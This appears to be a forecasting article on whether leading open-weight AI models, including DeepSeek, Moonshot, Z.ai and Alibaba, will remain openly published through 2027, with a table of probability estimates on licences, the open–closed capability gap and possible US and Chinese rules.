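DeepSeek has the best record of open releases and the loosest licence of the large Chinese developers. In August it raised its prices, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 for the text its models produce, which Mozilla calls the first increase in list price for an open model. This is a small warning sign, because a company that wants more revenue from its own service may come to resent other hosts that offer its models for less. But the increase is weak evidence that DeepSeek will stop publishing its models, since it kept doing so through several years in which it could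 have closed them.

Moonshot has tightened its licences, which suggests that it is losing money to companies that host its models, or fears it will. But it can respond to officials who worry about dangerous abilities by filtering the training data, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, instead of withholding the whole model.

Z.ai shows more warning signs than the other four open developers. It replaced the MIT licence with its own terms for GLM-5.3, and it is a listed company, which Lambert says exposes it to pressure over its share price. In software, closures often came a year or two after a sale of shares. Z.ai's models are also unusually good at hacking. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If governments press any open developer to hold a model back, that developer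 will probably be Z.ai.

The midpoints of these ranges add up to 4.4 open flagships, about one fewer than the two-state calculation gives. About half of the difference comes from the six closed developers, five of which were closed at every year-end in the count. The other half comes from the five open developers, whose average risk of closing is about 21%, compared with 10% in the simple count. The simple count is based on one closure and leaves out Alibaba's return to closed weights in November.

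### Forecasts about the gap, the law and licences

| Outcome on 31 December 2027 | Estimate | Observation that would move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five of the eleven flagships are open | 70–80% | China stops an open release: down to 45% |
| At least one of the five flagships now open has been replaced by a closed one | 55–70% | All five developers publish their next flagship by July: down to 40% |
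| By Raschka's method, the best open model is 60 to 180 days behind | 55–70% | No open model matches Claude Fable 5.2 by June: down to 40% |
| A US rule in force lets officials stop an American developer from publishing weights | 7–15% | Investigators trace a major attack on American infrastructure to a downloaded model: up to 35% |
| A US rule in force bars ordinary companies from using Chinese weights | 8–18% | Congress extends the purchasing bans to all government contractors: up to 30% |
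| China is known to have refused or suspended an open release of a flagship | 5–12% | The final export list drops the automatic licence: up to 35% |
| The best open-weight model has an MIT or Apache licence | 20–35% | DeepSeek leads the open models in the autumn: up to 65% |
| Alibaba has published, during 2027, a general model of at least 20 billion parameters under such a licence | 88–95% | It restricts commercial use of the mid-sized Qwen4 models: down to 50% |

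The estimates for individual developers help with the first two rows, but multiplying them would assume that the developers act independently. If the five open developers did, the chance that at least one would close its flagship would be 69%. But three of them are Chinese, depend on the same government and compete for the same scarce chips. These shared causes make it more likely that several will close their flagships together and less likely that exactly one will. The estimate for at least one closure is therefore a little below 69%, and the chance that fewer than three flagships remain open is 6–12%, higher than independence would imply. The chance that six or more are open is 12–20%.

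The forecast for the lag is deliberately wide. In Raschka's examples, leading open models were 64 to 130 days behind on the day of release, and the lag then grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. A closed lab's next big advance could push it past 180 days, particularly if American chip rules slow Chinese training. It could also fall below 60 days if someone releases a strong open model in December 2027. There is about a 3–7% chance that an open model matches the best closed one, which would make the lag zero.

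American restrictions are possible but would face more opposition than in July 2026, since Amazon and Meta now have large open models to defend. A ban on using Chinese weights is somewhat more likely than a limit on American publishing, because those companies might gain from it. The figure for China is low because its draft rules make approval of open releases automatic.

The last two rows separate the top of the market from the middle. Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta have put revenue limits on their largest open models, and a developer that takes the lead in 2027 will have the same reason to do so. The reason is weaker for a mid-sized model. Alibaba gives up little by letting others use one freely, and Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new adaptations in February 2026 started from one of its Qwen models.
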